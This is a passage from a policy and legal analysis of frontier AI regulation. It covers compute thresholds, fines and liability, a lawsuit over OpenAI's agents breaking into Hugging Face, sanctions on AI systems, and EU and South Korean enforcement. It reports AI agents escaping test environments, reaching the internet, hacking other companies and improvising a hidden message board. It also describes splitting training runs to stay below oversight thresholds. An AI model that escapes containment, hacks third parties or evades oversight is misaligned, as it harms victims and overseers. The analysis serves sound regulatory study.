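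The compute used to run a model is a more basic problem, because a model often performs better if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the main threshold rules covers this compute. It suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it did enough extra computation on each task.

That extra work can require little computing power. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a trillion-parameter model made 1,000 attempts at a problem and wrote 10,000 tokens each time, it would use about 2 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could perform in 14 hours. A criminal who needed to solve only one problem could easily afford this, and no threshold on training would apply to it.

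Ansari examined 20 methods of overseeing models in use and found that 15 already had a basis in commercial products. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates, and he rated none of them adequate against a hostile government. Cloud companies could extend their customer checks to cover running models, but they would have to handle vast numbers of small requests instead of a few large training jobs, and inspecting those requests would intrude much more on privacy.

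Developers can also spread training over several sites, so that no single one is large enough to attract attention. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data, but newer methods need much less. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a ten-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of SB 53's threshold, so these methods do not yet threaten rules aimed at frontier models. They are a more immediate problem for a cap like Scher's, because a developer could reach 10^24 operations in 90 days with 20 sites of 16 H100s each, and none of them would exceed the size at which his proposal begins monitoring.

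## Penalties and liability

Developers weigh the cost of obeying the law when they split up a training run to stay below a legal threshold or skip a promised safety test. Legislators can make disobeying more expensive through penalties, which a company pays to the state, and liability, which makes it compensate the people it harms.

### When a fine deters

In symbols, Gary Becker's condition for deterrence is:

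p × F > G

To deter a breach, the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment has to exceed the gain from the breach. Suppose a developer has promised a month of testing before a release and would make an extra $100 million in profit by skipping it. The fine has to exceed $1 billion if the chance of punishment is 10%, but only $200 million if the chance is 50%.

The table shows how the largest fines would affect an imaginary developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $95,000 a minute.

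| Law | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it | Expected fine at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes | $100,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover, here $1.5 billion | 11 days | $150 million |

The EU maximum would deter this developer from skipping the tests, because $150 million is more than $100 million. California's maximum would not deter it, even if punishment were certain. If the chance of punishment were 10%, the state would need to win the maximum for more than 1,000 violations. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so a court might count each day separately, but one skipped month of testing would still be unlikely to count as 1,000 violations. SB 53's penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*,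 also ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so many fines would presumably fall below the maximum.

The EU caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act counts turnover in the previous financial year, so $1.5 billion is only illustrative. If the developer had grown quickly and earned $20 billion the year before, the maximum would be $600 million and the expected fine $60 million, which is too little to deter it.

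Legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither figure would have deterred the developer in the example. The final maximum is a thousandth of the smallest property loss that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first serious violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $50 million for a $500 million training run.

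Becker's condition leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and lost customers, which give a large company reasons to obey even a law with small fines. These reasons depend on the public learning of the breach and caring about it.

### What a statute can add to fines

A company that expects to pay $1.5 billion in five years, and can earn 10% a year on the money until then, should value that cost at about $930 million today. By the time it pays, the model will be obsolete and the executives who skipped the tests may have left.

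Raising a fine also has no effect once it exceeds what the company owns. Consider a start-up with $2 billion in assets whose model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so a $10 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth the money. But the start-up cannot lose more than its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million and it has no financial reason to pay for the precaution. The economist Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

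A court can issue an injunction ordering a company to stop a practice, and punish the company for contempt if it continues. Unlike a legislature setting a fine, the judge does not have to work out how much the company gains from the practice. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention injunctions, so California would probably have to seek one under another law, as it is doing over the July intrusion.

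Stan reports that the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market. If the imaginary developer earned a fifth of its revenue there, a complete ban would cost it about $27 million a day in sales, and after eight weeks the total would exceed the maximum fine. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information, which makes it harder to hide a breach.

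**Duties for executives.** After Enron collapsed, Congress required the chief executives of public companies to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. An AI statute could similarly require a chief executive to certify that the company had followed its safety framework. A company can often reimburse an executive's fine, but the executive must serve any prison sentence personally.

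Executives might respond by avoiding bad news, so the duty would have to include making reasonable enquiries. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined a total of $250 over rats in one of its warehouses. He had delegated the problem, but he had the authority to make sure someone fixed it.

**Compulsory insurance.** If the start-up had to insure against the full $50 billion, an insurer would charge at least $50 million to cover the expected damage. The start-up would then save money by spending $10 million to remove the risk, as long as the insurer noticed and lowered the premium. Insurers would therefore have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards.

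No insurer would cover $50 billion alone, and insurers have little past data for pricing AI disasters. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Nuclear power offers a partial solution. American operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings total coverage to about $16 billion. Above that, Congress would have to decide who pays. A fund for frontier AI would have far fewer contributors than the nuclear one, so each would have to commit much more money.

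*The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) recommends combining three approaches to harm by AI agents: deterrence, market-driven governance and quick relief for victims. Insurance contributes to all three, but it would do little to deter a developer whose premium did not depend on its behaviour.

### Negligence and strict liability

Victims usually get none of the money from a fine, so they have to sue for compensation. Most would rely on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The California Assembly's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, uses the example of a company that makes navigation software for self-driving cars to explain what a victim has to prove. The company skips recommended tests to save money. At an unmarked road closure, the software accelerates instead of stopping, and the car injures a pedestrian.

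The pedestrian has to show that the company owed the public a duty of care and that a careful company would have tested for closed roads. The pedestrian also has to show that the failure to test was a substantial cause of a foreseeable injury, and that the injury led to losses such as medical bills.

In a negligence case over the July intrusion, Hugging Face would have strong evidence of carelessness in OpenAI's decision to restart its evaluations on 7 July. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the break-in, and that its executives had pressed for faster testing. Causation also looks easy to show, because the agents broke in during the restarted evaluations.

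The hardest part of a negligence claim would be showing a recoverable loss. In California, a company generally cannot recover purely financial losses in negligence from someone with whom it had no special relationship. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income during a gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. A court might treat the cost of checking servers and replacing credentials the same way.

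Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. If a tiger escapes and injures someone, its keeper must usually pay, however good the cage was. Courts apply similar rules to explosives and other abnormally dangerous activities, and to defective products. Product liability would be hard to apply to the prototype that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never sold it. To use the rule for dangerous activities, Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that testing a hacking model with its safeguards off is abnormally dangerous.

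A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to the institute's one-page summary (2026), they could bring class actions for up to six years after discovering the injury. Developers could not use contracts to force others to cover their liability, or make victims waive their rights or go to private arbitration.

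A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party has substantially altered the model. Companies that contributed to a harm could be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from whichever could afford it.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI prefers strict liability to penalties that depend on a developer's safety plan. It argues that developers should ask how to make their systems safe, rather than how to keep the attorney general from proving a plan inadequate. Strict liability also lets courts use what they know after a disaster, when the cause is clearer than it was to the plan's writer.

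The main objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation. As the commentary says, it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, but developers do not receive all the benefits of their products. For example, a model might bring society $10 billion in benefits, of which its developer would keep $1 billion, and cause $2 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $8 billion overall, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion by releasing the model. The developer could raise its prices, though probably not by enough if rivals sold similar models. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes, as the first model bill does, reduces this problem, but victims of ordinary incidents must then prove negligence.

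### When an agent acts unprompted

Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant when an independent and unforeseeable event came between the carelessness and the harm. A developer could argue that its AI agent's own decision was such an event. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 added with effect from 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" to the plaintiff.

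The law firm Baker Botts writes that some developers have tried this argument, but the California Assembly analysis found that no court had tested it. In the closest well-known example, Air Canada suggested to a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a bereavement fare, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

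Supporters of AB 316 wanted to settle the question before developers could spend years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego told legislators that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace came under the same product liability laws as a corner shop. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability and bar arguments about foreseeability and user error.

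The final text mostly addresses TechNet's objections. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. In a negligence case over the July intrusion, for example, OpenAI could point out that its agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials. If a jury put Hugging Face's losses at $10 million and its share of the blame at 20%, Hugging Face would recover $8 million.

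The prohibited defence is close to the permitted ones. OpenAI could not argue that it was blameless because the agents had acted on their own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face. That argument would be weak in the July case, since OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking and knew that agents had already escaped. It would be stronger for a developer whose agent misbehaved in an entirely new way during routine office work.

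### The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, seven weeks before the state did. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case that seeks to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. Duball calls it a class action, but Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST is representing itself. LASST is not seeking damages for anyone.

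The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Its main allegations, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), are that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused others to do so, took data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". OpenAI called the intrusion serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

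Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue directly under the computer-access law. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers almost any unlawful business practice but requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the intrusion. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association in a case against the insurer Aetna.

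Hugging Face would be a much stronger plaintiff than LASST, because the computer-access law lets victims recover the cost of checking their systems after a break-in. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons". One such reason may be that OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face.

LASST's main difficulty is the word "knowingly". Lotz reports that the complaint alleges both that the agents themselves knew they lacked permission and that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The complaint cites a report by the testing group METR, which found that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning.

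The law normally attributes to a company what its employees learn at work. If a court treated AI agents like employees, the agents' reasoning could prove OpenAI's knowledge, but no settled rule requires courts to do so. AB 316 would not help much here, because it prevents a developer from blaming its AI but does not establish that the developer knew what the AI was doing.

Wilful blindness usually means that someone believed a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. LASST can point out that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and, according to its complaint, seized control of the package software a month later. But OpenAI can point to the repairs it made before restarting the evaluations. A careless company might honestly have thought those repairs were enough.

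OpenAI could also argue that AB 316 does not apply, because the statute concerns harm to the plaintiff. The agents broke into Hugging Face, and LASST's loss was the staff time it chose to spend responding.

Even if LASST wins, little might change. It wants an order against "knowingly accessing" computers without authorisation, including through AI agents. If OpenAI's agents escaped again, the company could again reply that it had not known. An order requiring secure test environments and a pause after every escape would be easier to enforce, because a judge could check whether OpenAI had complied.

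The uncertainty affects developers too. According to Duball, Anthropic warned potential investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm.

### The SAFE AI Act's liability rule

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. OpenAI's best defence under the computer-access law is that it did not intend its agents to attack anyone, but saying so would help prove the victim's case under the SAFE AI Act.

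| Basis for a claim | What the victim must prove | How it fits the July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct caused a foreseeable loss | Strong evidence of carelessness, but the loss may be purely financial |
| California's computer-access law | Knowing access without permission, and a loss | OpenAI's knowledge is disputed |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | OpenAI never sold the prototype |
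| Model bill on strict liability | A frontier model caused catastrophic harm | Damage probably far too small; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | An unintended action by a model against a third party | Appears to fit; not law |

Developers' liability would depend heavily on the SAFE AI Act's final definitions. If a criminal told an AI agent to rob a bank, the user would have intended the robbery but the developer would not. Drafters who wanted developers to pay only for loss of control would have to exclude such cases. They would also need to specify whether victims could claim purely financial losses, which may be the only losses in most hacking incidents.

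Rep. Lori Trahan, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Sanctions on the AI system itself

Some writers have considered punishing an AI system directly. An authority could reduce an agent's computing power, cancel its credentials or take away its access to money and the internet. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not propose it. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that AI systems with rights to hold property and make contracts would have something to lose, and therefore a reason to cooperate with people.

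Restricting an AI system's resources can prevent harm even if the restriction doesn't matter to the system's goals. For example, an agent without network access cannot hack another company over the internet. A sanction would deter a system only if it mattered to the system's goals and the system expected it. Nobody has shown that such deterrence would work reliably on current models. A system that aimed to keep its resources would also have a reason to hide its mistakes.

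It is also unclear which system a court would be punishing. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model and replace them all with a new version a month later. If one copy broke into a bank's computers, the court would have to decide whether the sanction covered the other copies, or a successor trained from the same weights.

Lawyers mostly place duties on people and companies because those parties can compensate victims and change how they build or use a system. Baker Botts connects AB 316 to a 1979 IBM principle that a computer cannot be held accountable. If the law made an agent responsible for its own debts, a developer could give a risky agent a small budget and leave victims able to claim only from that budget.

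The law sometimes treats things as defendants. Under American admiralty law, for example, a creditor can sue a ship and have it seized. This works because the ship is valuable and its owner will usually pay to get it back. Seizing a model would put similar pressure on its developer, but it would not make the model any harder to copy.

A statute could make developers responsible for limiting a model's resources as a safety measure. If a model escaped, for example, the statute could require its developer to keep it and its successors off the internet until they passed new containment tests. If the developer restored access too soon, the state could fine the developer and hold the executive who approved the decision personally responsible.

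## How regulators in Europe and South Korea have used their powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models. By early December it had questioned more than 30 of them but, as far as is publicly known, had not tested a model, ordered a change or imposed a fine. South Korea's AI law took effect in January, but the government has promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

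### The EU's powers, in the order a case would use them

*Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the AI Act set out the European Commission's four main powers. The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access that can include source code | The information was insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
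| 93 | Require corrections, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline. The Commission does not have to allege a breach first, so it can send the same questions to many companies at once.

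If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July, lists the kinds of access the office can demand, including access to the weights and the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Evaluators can ask for everything that the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, because a developer could otherwise study the tests and train its next model to pass them.

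This is much better access than the outside researchers had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission can also hire independent experts to do the work. It has to consider any contracts the experts had with developers in the previous 12 months, but these do not automatically disqualify them.

Article 93 calls corrective measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. The measures include requiring compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. To require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first carry out an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". It could restrict or withdraw the model without meeting that condition, though a court would probably ask why a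 milder measure was not enough.

A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. If the developer then breaks one, the Commission can reopen the case. The promises that Anthropic made to the US Commerce Department in June, and those that six companies made to the White House in September, were not legally binding.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the breach to act. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

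The July rules let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the developer appears to have broken the Act. By contrast, the American order against Anthropic's models in June was not based on any published safety rule.

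The Commission's power to order interim measures may be open to challenge, because the AI Act's provisions on model developers do not mention it. A company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had withheld. In reply, the Commission could cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice let it order interim measures in antitrust cases even though the regulation then in force did not mention them.

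### The requests of 24 August

The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, quotes an official who complained in March that the larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of their training data. Some smaller developers had been more forthcoming.

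The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the main subjects in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*:

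- how developers protect their models, physically and online, from theft by people or by an AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission also formally asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the training data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

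Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August, but she said the AI Office had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office wrote to the two American companies because the documents they had volunteered about their agents' break-ins were insufficient.

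The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term from EU competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the company does not answer, the Commission can adopt a formal decision that requires an answer, and fine the company if it still refuses. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for AI, in which the Commission would send a second request if the first went unanswered, before imposing a fine.

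The AI Act does not distinguish between a simple request for information and one made by formal decision. Article 91 says that the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. The Commission could therefore fine a developer that ignored a simple request, but it might prefer to send a formal decision first, so that the company could not claim in court to have misunderstood.

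The Commission's next known step was to send OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

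American officials can ask similar questions without an AI statute, as Alabama did in August under its law on deceptive trade practices. The EU's power is more useful because the Commission can ask about dangerous practices that have misled nobody and, if it doubts the answers, demand access to the model and test it. It has not yet demanded such access, so nobody knows how well this would work or how hard a developer would resist.

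The Commission may also have to defend its jurisdiction. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission can request information before that is settled, since it does so partly to assess whether the company has complied. To fine a developer over the escape itself, it would have to show that the Act applied.

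### A company blog post

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The complaint is only partly fair to the AI Office. OpenAI did report the intrusion, although it is unclear whether the report arrived before the post. OpenAI published the post the day after it traced the attack to its own agents, so it could have met the code of practice's five-day reporting deadline even if officials read the post first. A more active AI Office would not have changed this, but a duty to report the earlier escapes, in May and June, might have.

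The Commission does not seem to have answered Benifei directly. On 31 July senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). In early September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

Later events strengthened Benifei's complaint. In September, independent security researchers revealed the May incident involving OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, the Ruby package registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents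 had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act's unclear definition makes easy.

The AI Office has tried to depend less on what companies choose to tell it. In August it opened one channel for complaints from the public, one for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. These would not have helped much in the RubyGems case unless an OpenAI employee had come forward, because the researchers who found the evidence had to work out for themselves whose agents were responsible.

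### Staff, national authorities and foreign companies

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If evaluating one model takes six people two months, evaluating every new frontier model at the recent pace of six every three months would occupy 24 people full-time. The other 12 would have to follow up incidents, check older models and develop new tests. The unit could probably manage a few thorough evaluations a year, but not a routine check of every frontier model.

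Staff numbers matter more because, under Article 93, the Commission must complete an evaluation before it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and can bring in outside experts, but these experts are scarce and many already work for developers.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders for more capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing use and test results. This matters because the Act's strictest duties depend on figures that developers report about themselves. The signatories also asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

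National authorities are further behind. Each of the 27 member states had to name a single contact point for enforcing the Act by 2 August 2025, but only eight had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing. The delay affects the rules on how people use AI, such as those for hiring software. It does not weaken the Commission's powers over OpenAI or Anthropic, because national authorities do not supervise general-purpose models. Legislators have postponed most of the high-risk rules, including the duty of human oversight, until at least December 2027. This gives governments time to catch up, but nobody can enforce those rules yet.

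Most frontier developers are based outside the EU, but Stan notes that the powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU. Non-EU developers generally have to appoint a representative there, who must answer the Commission's requests on their behalf. A company like OpenAI, with offices and paying customers in Europe, has strong reasons to cooperate.

The Commission has less influence over a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights and sells little in Europe. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, but the Commission would struggle to collect it from a company with no European assets, because courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. It could order the company to withdraw the model, but Europeans who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. Whether the Chinese companies replied to the requests will be an early sign of how far the Act reaches in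 practice, if the Commission ever discloses it.

### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems for medical care, hiring and loan decisions. High-impact systems also need human oversight and a plan for managing risks.

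The Act has separate safety duties for very large models. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the ministry. The duties start at 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, but a government decree adds conditions about how advanced and influential the model is. When the law took effect, officials reportedly thought that no existing model met all the conditions for the duties to apply.

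The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. The Act allows fines for only three things: failing to give users the advance notice, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea when the law requires one, and disobeying the ministry's order. A developer that neglected its safety duties could therefore be fined for it only after disobeying an order to correct the problem.

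The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The imaginary developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would earn that in 13 seconds. The sum might matter to a small Korean start-up, and start-ups were among the companies that complained the law was unclear.

The government responded with a grace period of at least a year. The ministry opened a help desk for companies and said it would investigate during this time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The earliest fines could therefore come in late January 2027, and there is almost no enforcement record to judge the law by. A grace period makes sense for a start-up that does not know whether its product counts as high-impact, but less so for the largest developers, which have lawyers and already meet similar duties in Europe. The government could have limited the delay to small companies.

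South Korea's requirement that some foreign companies appoint a representative may prove more useful than its fines. It applies to companies above certain levels of worldwide revenue, Korean AI sales or daily Korean users, and gives the ministry someone within its jurisdiction to question. The EU created a similar requirement for the same reason.

South Korea has so far acted more forcefully against AI companies under its older privacy law than under the AI Basic Act. In 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined the start-up Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, more than three times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. Scatter Lab had trained a chatbot on people's private messages without proper consent. In February 2025, on the commission's advice, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea for more than two months while it corrected its handling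 of personal data. In both cases the commission had investigators, an established law and a clear violation, but it could not have used that law against a dangerous model whose developer had not misused personal data.
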